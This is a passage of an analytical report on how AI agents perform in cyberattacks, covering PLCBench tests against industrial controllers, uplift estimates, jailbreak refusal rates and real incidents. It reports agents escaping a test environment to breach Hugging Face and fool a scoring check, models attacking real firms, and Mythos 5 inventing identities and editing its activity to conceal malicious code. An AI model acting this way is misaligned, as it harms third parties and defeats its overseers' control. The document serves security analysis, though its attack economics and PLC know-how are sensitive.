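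AISI reported that the newer version of Mythos Preview later completed the Cooling Tower range in three of ten attempts, so its true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Like AISI's other ranges at the time, Cooling Tower had no defenders. AISI's posts through late October include no newer result, so it is unclear how much better the GPT-6 models would do.

*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested what an agent can do once it can reach industrial equipment. The researchers connected four commercial programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run pumps, valves and heaters, to four simulated processes. The agent received the controller's network address, a description of the process and a harmful goal, such as overfilling a tank. It had to work out how to communicate with the controller and which stored values affected the process, then keep the process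 in the harmful state for 30 seconds. Each run was limited to 100 actions and one hour.

| Model | Successful runs, of 48 | Controller and process pairs solved at least once, of 16 | Pairs solved in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 38 | 16 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15 | 10 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 | 3 | 0 |

GPT-5.5 had failed in the IT part of Cooling Tower, but it succeeded in 79% of these runs. For this model at least, reaching the controller may have been harder than misusing it.

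Of the 165 failed runs, 98 ended before the agent had read any data from the controller. In another 62, the agent changed a relevant value but couldn't keep the process in the harmful state. In a further experiment, agents had to deal with only one common protocol. All 60 runs got as far as changing a relevant value, but only half achieved the goal, so the agents still had trouble controlling the process. When Zhou and colleagues gave agents more readings from the process, successes rose from 38 to 57 in 90 matched runs.

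These failures are not good evidence that the models would still fail if allowed more actions. GPT-5.5 had succeeded in 28 runs by the fiftieth action and in 38 by the hundredth, so some of its other runs might have succeeded with more. The three weakest models never read any data from two of the controllers in a combined 72 runs. But on one of those controllers, 40 of the 48 failed runs across all models had used every action allowed.

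The test was also easier than attacking a real plant. The controllers accepted changes from anyone who could reach them, and the automatic protections did not fully rule out the harmful states. The test had no real machinery to damage and no operator to intervene. *PLCBench* therefore shows that agents can learn to misuse an unfamiliar controller, but it does not show that they can wreck a plant.

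### Knowing how a particular plant breaks

Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) argues that attackers mostly lack knowledge of the machinery, and draws on about forty incidents collected by the security company Kaspersky. In one, an intruder who understood refrigeration destroyed the compressors at an Israeli food producer, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. In the same quarter, a programming error caused malware aimed at Israeli water plants to delete itself, and its developers had never finished the part meant to cause damage.

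The second case supports the argument less strongly, because a programming error was enough to stop the attack. An agent could probably have fixed the error, but the developers would still have needed to know what to do to the plant. The criminals at Harrow would have a similar problem if they wanted to sabotage one of its customers. They could learn from Harrow's designs how its controllers work, but not how a particular water utility has connected them or which pump the utility can't do without.

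CSET's *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, written before today's language models, predicted that machine learning would help advanced attackers model an industrial process but would not help less sophisticated ones. The *PLCBench* results are evidence against the prediction about less sophisticated attackers, because the agents learned a good deal about their targets by making changes and watching the effects. In a live plant, though, each experiment could alert the staff.

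Real attacks have shown less. At a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, attacked as part of the campaign mentioned above, the attacker showed no meaningful knowledge of industrial systems. Claude identified one server as a gateway to those systems on its own, but its attempts to guess the password failed. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker got into the control systems. It concluded that current models make industrial systems easier for intruders to notice but don't give intruders new abilities to attack them.

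In August, the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against poorly protected Siemens controllers. The agencies judge that the attackers are probably studying their targets and preparing to disrupt them later. In Zhou and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 succeeded in all 12 of its runs on the S7-300, one of the controller families the agencies list.

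Even an attacker who understands the plant may not be able to damage it. Many plants have a safety system that shuts equipment down when readings become dangerous, and staff who can close a valve by hand. Zhou and colleagues recommend keeping safety mechanisms independent of anything an intruder can change through the controller, but they did not test this. Plants don't always have that separation, and the agencies' list of targeted devices includes Siemens safety controllers. Staff also need to know that something is wrong, and Help Net Security reports that attackers in the United States made operators' screens show false data. The intruder at the food producer locked operators out of the central controller.

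### Which obstacles money can remove

Some of these obstacles come from what a model can't do, and others from people, institutions or physical equipment. An attacker can get past several of them by hiring someone.

| Obstacle | Kind of obstacle | What hiring people can do |
|---|---|---|
| Getting from the office network to the controllers | Lack of ability in some models | A skilled intruder can take over |
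| Working with an unfamiliar controller | Lack of ability, mostly in weaker models | A control engineer can take over |
| Knowing how a particular plant breaks | Both | An engineer helps, and an insider helps more |
| Entering a building | Outside constraint | Removes it, at some risk of arrest |
| Turning cryptocurrency into spendable money | Outside constraint | A launderer may do it for a share |
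| Convincing a victim that paying will help | Outside constraint | Very little |
| Independent safety systems and alert staff | Outside constraint | Little, unless an insider cooperates |

Hiring people brings back some of the problems that agents were supposed to remove. An engineer or a launderer expects payment, works at human speed, and might cheat the group or talk to the police. Many criminals may also be unable to afford such help. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a criminological study of AI in cybercrime, stresses that much of the business is low-budget.

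A government that wants to sabotage a plant is in a better position than a criminal seeking a ransom, because it can keep engineers on its payroll and doesn't need the victim to pay or anyone to launder the proceeds. Once its AI agents reach the controllers, the main outside constraints left are the need for information about that particular plant, its independent safety systems and the people on site.

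## What agents and humans each did in real intrusions

Real intrusions involve defenders, employees and money, and most tests leave out at least one of these. In the best-documented hostile campaign, people chose the victims and checked the results, while an agent did most of the technical work. In 2026, agents being tested accidentally broke into real organizations and completed whole intrusions without anyone directing them.

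### An espionage campaign run mostly by a model

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that spies had used Claude Code, its coding agent, to attack companies and government agencies. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Reveals it Detected and Stymied a Recent Cyber Breach* reports that the company noticed the activity in mid-September. The attackers targeted roughly 30 organizations and breached a few. Anthropic believes they were a Chinese state-sponsored group.

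People chose the objectives and built software that divided the work into small tasks. According to Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, the model then handled reconnaissance, exploitation, lateral movement and data collection, using familiar open-source tools. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Attack Reveals New Risks for Industries and Regulators* reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. People stepped in occasionally, often with comments as brief as "Yes, continue."

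That percentage describes how the attackers divided the labor, but it doesn't show that they could have done without the 10% to 20% that people did. An attacker could easily automate a two-word approval, but people also had to correct the model. According to Irregular, the model regularly claimed access it didn't have and presented public information as an important discovery. People had to check whether stolen passwords worked and whether findings were worth pursuing, which slowed the campaign.

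In Heelan's terms, the agent failed to check its own answers. Part of this looks easy to fix, because a program can test whether a password works. Judging whether a stolen document matters to an intelligence service is harder to automate. The model was from 2025, and these errors may have become rarer since then, but nobody has published a comparable record for a newer model in a hostile campaign.

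The evidence comes almost entirely from Anthropic. The Express Tribune points out that the company published a detailed narrative without the technical data others would need to confirm it. The public doesn't know which organizations the attackers breached or how much they took. Anthropic could see what the attackers asked of Claude, but probably not what they did on their own computers, so its estimate may leave out some human work. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its models are capable and that its monitoring catches misuse. Irregular accepts Anthropic's account, but it tests models for Anthropic and sells simulations of such attacks, so its agreement is not independent confirmation.

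### Extortion and industrial targets

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort them. Claude helped decide which data to take and how much to demand, and it wrote the ransom notes. Some of the demands exceeded $500,000.

In 2026, the best-described hostile operation was the Mexican campaign that Dragos analyzed. A person ran it with help from Claude and OpenAI's models. Dragos found that the attacker never reached the controls at the Monterrey water utility. This finding is more believable because Dragos sells protection for industrial systems and would gain from a more alarming one.

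The five US agencies that warned about Siemens controllers in August have no product to sell, but they want plant operators to act. The only role they attributed to AI was writing scripts, so the warning is not evidence that an agent chose the targets or acted alone.

### Hugging Face

The most complete intrusion by agents so far began during a test. In July 2026, OpenAI was running several models on ExploitGym, the benchmark for building exploits, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

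By July 8, the agents had internet access. On July 10, one of them found working Hugging Face credentials left exposed online. On July 11, agents used two zero-days to take data from Hugging Face's servers and run code on them, and by July 12 they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

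People set the ExploitGym tasks, reduced the safeguards and gave some agents far more tokens than OpenAI's customers can use, but nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report left out the agents' exact instructions.

The large budgets seem to have let the agents search at length for another way to score, even if they didn't help solve the tasks. Of the benchmark's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and some of those may be impossible. On a message board the agents had improvised, 93% of the tasks they discussed were among these 198. OpenAI found that as agents used more reasoning, some tried increasingly risky workarounds. An agent that can't complete a step at any budget may therefore still find a way around it.

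Two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, studied the agents' transcripts. Forlini reports that they counted 1,200 agents on the message board, 700 of which took part in the attack. The agents divided up the tasks and sometimes disrupted each other's work. An operation of that size is weak evidence of what one agent could do on an ordinary budget.

The intrusion also gained the agents nothing. According to METR and Redwood, the agents had already found a way to produce the answer to any task, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring software worked so they could fool it. OpenAI says its version of that software never ran the check they were trying to beat. The agents had spent days acting on a mistaken belief they couldn't test, much as an intruder can't test whether a contractor has seen an alert.

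Hugging Face caught the intrusion with its own monitoring, which uses language models to sort alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) says the agents had moved through the company's internal systems over a weekend. The company has since arranged for serious alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that its weekend response had been slower. If so, the delay helped the agents, as it would help an attacker who started attacking Harrow Pumps on a Friday evening.

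OpenAI took longer to notice the intrusion. Its agents had been leaving each other messages since May and had caused an outage on July 4, but the company didn't open the investigation that uncovered the intrusion until July 19. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already revoked them. The agents had not been quiet, so the delay is better evidence of weak monitoring than of stealth.

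This is the best-supported case of the year. OpenAI's and Hugging Face's accounts agree on what happened, even though OpenAI had reason to play down its responsibility and Hugging Face had reason to stress it. Outside researchers also read about 1,300 transcripts, although OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to 13.

### Anthropic's search of its own tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) reports that three models had broken into the systems of three real organizations. Irregular had built the tests, and a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic had left the tests connected to the internet. The Record contrasts this with OpenAI's case, in which the agents had to exploit a zero-day to get out of their test environment.

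- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name matched that of its fictional target. In four runs, it took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.
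- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one.

The models worked alone and succeeded with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. These break-ins fit the test results on initial access, in which agents did well against simple or known flaws, but they add little to the evidence on hardened targets.

Mythos 5 also ran into an outside constraint when it needed a phone number to register an email account. It tried several ways to get money for one, and all of them failed. It then found a free email provider that didn't require a number. Lack of money delayed the attack but didn't stop it, because a free substitute existed. A ransom attack has no such workaround, since it succeeds only if a victim pays.

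The research model stopped once it recognized that its target was real, but this was probably luck. In a later assessment, Anthropic restarted the model from points in the same run and found that it usually continued the attack. The company also withdrew its July claim that the models had attacked because they mistook the real internet for part of the exercise. It now thinks their reasoning was biased and that they dismissed strong evidence that the systems were real. Mythos 5 kept attacking when researchers made that evidence clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

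The later assessment also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into real systems. Anthropic's first search had missed it. A second search, covering about 481 million transcripts, found no other cases as serious. Anthropic had an interest in blaming set-up errors, so its admission that the models were more at fault makes the revised account more credible. METR has agreed to investigate independently.

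### A maintainer who refused

AISI's *Incident Report* describes what happened when an agent needed a person's cooperation. In late July, AISI ran one task 122 times with several models and deliberately gave them internet access. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These runs weren't fully independent, because some agents reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind.

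In the most serious case, Mythos 5 proposed malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Another person suspected that code from the agent was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

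One refusal is weak evidence that people will usually stop an agent. If one maintainer in ten would have accepted the code, an attacker who tried 22 similar projects would have a 90% chance of at least one acceptance, provided that nobody warned the others. The agent also had no instructions to deceive anyone, whereas an attacker could tell it to deceive people and give it better cover. AISI has a professional interest in finding dangerous behavior, but it also discloses its own mistakes in this report. It was not watching the runs live, and it gave some agents a faulty task description that made the task seem impossible by the intended route.

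### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026, Cathedral, a startup that sells AI security tools to US companies and the government, told Anthropic that it had entered Anthropic's internal systems. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* that Cathedral's agents got in through third-party software in under 12 hours. Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws.

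The fullest account is 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the Washington Post's coverage. Cathedral, the startup in the title, reached meeting notes, pay and job offer details, and internal chats about advanced models. Anthropic confirmed the researchers had entered limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems, but said they had not reached model weights, the code of its AI systems or customers' conversations with its models.

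Anthropic also said that Cathedral had first spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. If that is right, the 12 hours don't include those failed attempts. The case would also be a rare public example of agents failing against a well-defended company and then getting in through a supplier. But several days is a short search, and the claim about Anthropic's software comes from Anthropic itself.

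The two companies disagree about how serious the intrusion was. Cathedral says the intrusion revealed a severe mismatch between new attack methods and the defenses of important American technology. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the risk to national security, broke some of the program's rules and did not disclose everything it had done. Cathedral replies that it accessed as little data as it could. Both have a commercial interest, since Cathedral sells a remedy and Anthropic needs customers to trust it with their data.

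Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, read a draft of Cathedral's report at the Washington Post's request. He said the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. By then the researchers had seen sensitive data.

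It is unclear how much of the work Cathedral's staff did themselves. They chose the target and ran the agents, and they may also have decided to switch to third-party software. The case is therefore better evidence of what skilled people can do with agents than of what agents can do alone.

### The steps side by side

The table shows who carried out each step in the cases with enough public detail.

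| Case | Choosing the target | Getting in | Moving further | Staying undetected | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | People | Agent, at a few of about 30 targets | Agent, while people approved and checked | Anthropic noticed | Agent collected data, people judged its value |
| Monterrey water utility | Person | – | Agent found the gateway but not the password | – | No access to the controls |
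| Hugging Face | Agents | Agents | Agents | Victim noticed within days | Agents took data but gained nothing by it |
| Anthropic's three July incidents | Agents | Agents, with basic techniques | Agent, in at least one case | The two victims Anthropic could reach had not noticed | Agents took credentials and reached live data |
| AISI's test | Agents | Failed when the maintainer refused | Not reached | AISI noticed | None |
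| Cathedral | People | People and agents | People and agents | Anthropic noticed part of it | Researchers saw pay details and internal chats |

These cases fill two gaps in the tests. AISI's ranges mostly start after initial access, but in these intrusions agents got into several real organizations from outside. The ranges also have no cloud systems, while at Hugging Face agents moved through cloud infrastructure in four regions. This shows that agents can handle more than small test networks, though one success isn't enough to estimate a success rate.

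Detection was as mixed in the real cases as in the tests. Hugging Face and AISI caught the agents, but two of Anthropic's accidental victims did not. Basic techniques had worked against both, so their monitoring may also have been weak.

No public case shows an agent collecting a ransom, laundering money or damaging an industrial plant without human help, but in most public cases nobody asked an agent to try.

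### Why the known cases are a skewed sample

The public usually learns about an intrusion only if somebody detects it, so known cases make attackers look noisier than they are. Suppose agents carry out 100 intrusions, 50 quiet and 50 noisy. If defenders detect 10% of the quiet ones and 90% of the noisy ones, they will find 5 quiet intrusions and 45 noisy ones. Anyone who studied only those 50 would conclude that agents are noisy 90% of the time instead of 50%.

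Public reports may overstate how often attackers rely on closed models. Anthropic found the espionage campaign because the attackers were using its service. If they had run a downloadable model on their own machines, Anthropic would have had no record of how they used it.

Accidents in tests partly avoid this bias, because the developer has a record of each run whether or not the victim noticed. Without Anthropic's records, the intrusions at the two organizations it could reach might still be unknown. But someone has to search the records, and Anthropic's first search missed a case. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. The count covers only incidents that people have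 found and disclosed, and many of them may not have involved an intrusion.

Accidents are also weak evidence of how agents would perform in a campaign with a goal. The research model that scanned 9,000 targets was free to break into whichever one was weakest. A group that wants Harrow's designs has to get into Harrow, so one success in 9,000 is almost no guide to its chances. The Hugging Face agents also had hundreds of helpers and budgets that few criminals could match.

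In other ways, the accidents may understate what an attacker could do. Nobody had told these agents to hide from the victims, look for the most valuable data or make money from it. The attack ended when the research model stopped, but a criminal could have restarted the model from an earlier point. In Anthropic's experiments, the model usually continued the attack after such a restart.

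## What the pattern means for threat models and estimates of uplift

A threat model describes who might attack, what they want and what they can do. Uplift is how much more an attacker can do with AI than without it. Because agents are much better at some steps than at others, the same agent can save a skilled group a few weeks of work and give another group an ability it never had.

### Why an average score misleads

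Suppose two agents both have an average success rate of 87.5% across the eight steps of an attack. The first succeeds 87.5% of the time at every step. The second always succeeds at seven steps and always fails at the eighth. With one try at each step, the first agent completes 34% of its attacks and the second completes none.

In Irregular's isolated challenges, for example, the simple average of the success rates in the three domains rose from 77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 84% for GPT-6 Astra, although evasion hardly changed. If an attack needed one success in each domain, the chance of completing it would have risen from 41% to 52%. GPT-6 Astra already has perfect scores in the other two domains, so the next model could raise the chance of completing the attack only by getting better at evasion.

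An average can also make an agent look less useful than it is, because attackers can avoid some steps or hire someone to do them. The agent's usefulness to a particular attacker depends on its success rate on the hardest step that the attacker can neither avoid nor outsource.

### The most that one cheap step can save

Suppose an attack on Harrow Pumps takes 100 days of skilled labor, 60 to build the exploit and 40 for everything else. If an agent cuts the exploit work to nearly nothing, the other 40 days remain, so the attack speeds up at most 2.5 times. By Amdahl's law, eliminating a step that takes up a fraction f of the work speeds up the whole by a factor of 1/(1 − f).

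If an agent cuts the exploit work from 60 days to 6, the total falls from 100 days to 46, a speed-up of about 2.2 times. Cutting the exploit work to zero would save only 6 more days. Halving the other 40 days of work would then double the speed again.

The limit of 2.5 applies if the group keeps attacking in the same way. But if exploits become almost free, the group might stop spending weeks studying one company and try the same exploit on every company that uses Harrow's remote-access product.

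The calculation also doesn't apply to a group that could never build the exploit. If such a group can do the other 40 days of work, an agent that builds the exploit lets it go from no attacks of this kind to one every 40 days. That change can't be expressed as a speed-up, because the old rate was zero. If the group could have bought the exploit, the agent saves it only the price. If the group also lacks some other essential skill, it still can't carry out the attack with the exploit alone.

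### Where the cost of an attack lies

Google DeepMind built an evaluation method around this reasoning. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI's main danger in cyberattacks is that it could sharply cut the cost of stages that used to be slow, expensive or dependent on rare skills.

Their method has four stages. They first chose seven representative types of attack, partly by analyzing more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. They then looked for bottlenecks, which they defined as phases that take at least 10% of an attack's resources. The third stage tests how far AI can reduce the cost of those phases, and the last combines the results into an estimate of how much cheaper each type of attack becomes.

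To check the bottlenecks, ten Google security experts estimated what it would cost to repeat 13 major attacks without AI. The table gives each phase's average share of the cost. The last column applies the formula above to that average share, so the figure for any one attack could be quite different.

| Phase | Average share of cost | Largest saving if the phase became free |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 35.9% | 1.56 times cheaper |
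| Reconnaissance | 19.2% | 1.24 times |
| Actions on objectives | 17.6% | 1.21 times |
| Exploitation | 9.8% | 1.11 times |
| Delivery | 8.3% | 1.09 times |
| Command and control | 6.4% | 1.07 times |
| Installation | 3.2% | 1.03 times |

Making both weaponization and reconnaissance free would cut the cost of the average attack by a factor of about 2.2, or roughly 55%. The 60% in the Harrow example is therefore high for a single step, at least by these estimates.

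The 13 cases are a poor guide to ordinary crime, because Rodriguez and colleagues chose attacks with exceptionally high impact, such as Stuxnet and WannaCry. The experts also assumed that a typical Google security specialist would do the work, at $500,000 a year. One case, the SolarWinds espionage campaign, raised the average share for actions on objectives from 11.0% to 17.6%.

A phase's share of the cost also doesn't show how likely that phase is to stop an attack. Sending a ransom demand takes almost no labor, but the gang earns nothing if the victim refuses to pay.

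Bottlenecks can also change quickly. When Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash in early 2025, it completed 40% of tasks in operational security (which includes avoiding discovery) but only 6% of tasks in exploiting vulnerabilities. GPT-6 Astra does better at exploitation than at operational security. The tests aren't directly comparable, and Gemini could run only 30 commands per challenge. Still, a threat model based on the 2025 scores would have treated exploitation as the lasting obstacle.

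### Estimating uplift step by step

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from a group led by the research organization SaferAI, is the most detailed public attempt to turn test scores into estimates of harm. It models nine kinds of attack. For each, it estimates the number of attackers, how many attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage a success causes. Multiplying these four numbers gives the expected damage per year.

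The researchers first set baseline values for attackers with little or no AI, using incident data and case studies. To estimate the chance of success, they divided each attack into steps from ATT&CK. They then asked how the values would change if attackers had a model with a given score on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, or BountyBench, which is based on flaws from bug bounty programs. Nine experts made estimates for one kind of attack, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. Language models acting as experts provided estimates on a larger scale, and a human expert checked these for implausible values. A simulation then combined the estimates and their uncertainty.

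The AI of 2025 raised expected damage in seven of the nine models. It increased both the number and quality of attacks, and it didn't consistently favor weak or strong attackers. The ATT&CK tactics with the largest uplift were execution, impact and initial access. In ATT&CK, "impact" covers actions such as locking or destroying data, so this result doesn't mean AI can persuade victims to pay.

Expected damage is the product of the four numbers, so if AI raises each by 50%, the damage rises about fivefold. Errors also multiply, so if each estimate is double the true value, the result is 16 times too high. The experts' estimates of uplift varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities, and varied more as the test tasks got harder. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

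The main weakness of these estimates is that they rely on judgment to link test scores to real attacks. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench measures whether an agent can avoid an alert defender or collect a ransom, so a higher score on them could raise the estimate for a step at which the model hasn't improved. OpenAI's models improved greatly at exploitation between GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-6 Astra, but their evasion scores stayed flat, so these estimates could overstate uplift for attacks that depend on stealth.

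An estimate that divides the attack into steps can include a step that agents fail at however much the attacker spends, but only if someone has measured that step or is willing to set the agent's chance of success at it to zero.

### Trials with human participants

A controlled trial can measure uplift more directly by comparing people who have AI with similar people who don't. Researchers have run several in biology. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with AI, novices without it, experts, and the models working alone. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the results of such studies. In one 2026 study with 57 novices, AI made them 4.16 times as accurate on biology tasks done on a computer. An earlier trial, in which 30 experts used Claude 3, found no significant uplift. A 2025 laboratory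 trial also found no significant uplift, but it had only eight participants and could easily have missed a real effect.

There is much less evidence of this kind for cyberattacks. Rodriguez and colleagues cite CyberSecEval 3, a 2024 study that included human operators working with a language model. Models at that time were far from completing a cyber range alone, so the study can't show how much today's agents would help.

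*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and Baruwal Chhetri, 2025) describes a trial in which 34 people looked for phishing emails and 24 looked for intrusions. With a language model's help, people flagged fewer harmless emails and missed fewer intrusions. This trial of defensive work is only indirect evidence, but if Harrow's contractor gets similar help, the criminals' advantage from AI will be smaller than we would estimate from testing attackers alone.

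If an agent can take over a network without help, a novice can in principle do so by starting the agent and leaving it alone. The results of models working alone on AISI's ranges are therefore evidence of very large uplift for novices on the steps the ranges cover.

A trial with people would be most useful for the other steps. It could test whether novices can get a model to cooperate, choose a realistic target and get the agent into the network. It could also test whether they notice when the agent falsely reports success, which people had to check for in the 2025 espionage campaign. Participants should face a network with active defenders, because otherwise the trial would leave out the step where agents have improved least.

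### Novices, criminal groups and states

Attackers differ in which steps they can already do, so the same agent affects them differently.

| Attacker | Main limits without AI | What agents change | What still limits the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Lack of skill at most steps | Several missing skills become available at once | Access to a capable model, and turning access into money |
| Criminal group | Skilled labor and the number of victims who pay | The group can attack more companies with fewer people | Victims who refuse to pay |
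| State | Experts' time, stealth and knowledge of particular targets | Each expert can run more operations | Staying hidden for months, and safety systems at industrial sites |

A novice gains most in relative terms, but a state may gain more in absolute terms. If an agent takes a novice from no successful intrusions a year to one, and a state team from 10 to 25, the state gains 15 intrusions from a speed-up of only 2.5 times. Those intrusions could also do far more damage, because the state has people who know how to use the access.

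In May 2025, the NCSC expected only highly capable states to get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations before 2027, because they had the money, data and expertise. It thought novices would improve from a low level of skill, mainly in opportunistic information gathering and disruption, as skilled criminals sold AI tools as a service. General-purpose models have since taken over more of the expert work than this forecast suggested. The Hugging Face intrusion also casts doubt on the NCSC's view that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027. But the intrusion doesn't show that a novice could have done the same, because the agents involved had reduced safeguards and very large budgets.

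That case also means threat models need to include agents that attack without being asked. OpenAI later built a test in which agents could attack nearby security systems instead of solving very hard tasks. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards tried to do so in 56% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. GPT-6 Astra's result is encouraging, but models may behave better when they suspect a test. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of being evaluated and that GPT-6.2 Astra showed even more signs of it.

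### One chosen target or thousands

Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of completing an attack on any given company, and a failed attempt alerts the victim. A spy who needs one particular company's designs has a 98% chance of failing, but a gang that tries the same attack on 5,000 companies can expect about 100 successes.

The gang can make money at an even lower success rate. If 15% of its victims paid Coveware's median ransom of $150,000, each successful attack would bring in about $22,500 on average. At $168 a run, GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, the gang would break even on computation with a success rate of 0.75%. The real break-even rate is probably higher, because the gang would also have to pay for initial access, labor and laundering, and because smaller victims tend to pay less.

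The average success rate across companies is the right figure for the gang, but the spy needs to know the chance of success at Harrow, which could be far higher or lower. A gang can skip hardened targets and rob someone else, so agents' failures against those targets are reassuring only for hardened organizations. The NCSC predicted a "digital divide" between systems that keep up with AI-enabled threats and a large number that don't.

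Attacking thousands of companies has its own risks. The more often a gang uses an exploit, the more likely someone is to discover it and fix the flaw. If the gang uses a closed model, thousands of similar runs also give its developer more chances to notice and ban the accounts.

### OpenAI's Critical threshold

AI companies use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) sets out two conditions for its "Critical" level in cybersecurity, and a model has to meet only one of them:

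- It can find zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new, end-to-end attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

In that statement, published on August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused internal work with the model that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. On September 1, it concluded that Astra was Critical, mainly because of the exploit tests and the attacks on a hardened browser and operating system described earlier. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release two days later. In November, OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol the same rating.

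A model can meet the threshold by being very good at finding and exploiting flaws even if it is poor at everything else, which is sensible because a skilled group may need no other help. But the rating is a poor estimate of how much harm a model could do, because neither condition covers avoiding detection or getting paid. GPT-6 Astra received the rating even though it solved none of Irregular's Elite challenges and scored 52% on evasion.

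Serious attacks also don't require a model rated Critical. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company had rated GPT-5.6 Sol only "High", the level below, and had rated no model Critical. In 2025, a criminal used an older Claude model to steal data from at least 17 organizations. A model far below the threshold can do a lot of damage if its user has many poorly defended targets to choose from.

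The wording also leaves room to debate whether one browser and one operating system count as "many" hardened systems. But OpenAI had a commercial reason to avoid a rating that delayed the release, so its decision to apply the rating is more credible than a decision not to apply it would have been.

Murray and colleagues object to such thresholds more generally, because companies that measure capability and not risk can't show how much their safeguards reduce risk or whether those safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI could keep the threshold as a trigger for safeguards and also publish success rates for each step, stating the budget and whether anyone was defending. Outsiders could then work out which attackers a model would help most.

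### How long safeguards hold attackers back

A jailbreak is an attempt to trick a model into ignoring its safety rules. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If each request succeeded or failed independently, an attacker would need 34 requests for a 95% chance of at least one success with Astra, and six with Sol. An attacker would also have to get past OpenAI's other defenses, which include software that screens requests and monitoring that can lead to a ban. OpenAI initially limited access for advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

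Newer models don't always resist misuse better. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol resisted jailbreaks less well, and that adjusting what they would refuse only partly fixed the problem.

Most of these safeguards work because the developer controls access to the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, are public. Anyone can download it and run it where the developer can't monitor it or ban the user. AISI points out that people with the weights can often undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests, and that developers can't recall copies that people have downloaded. Safeguards on a closed model therefore hold back a determined attacker only until an open-weight model of similar ability appears.

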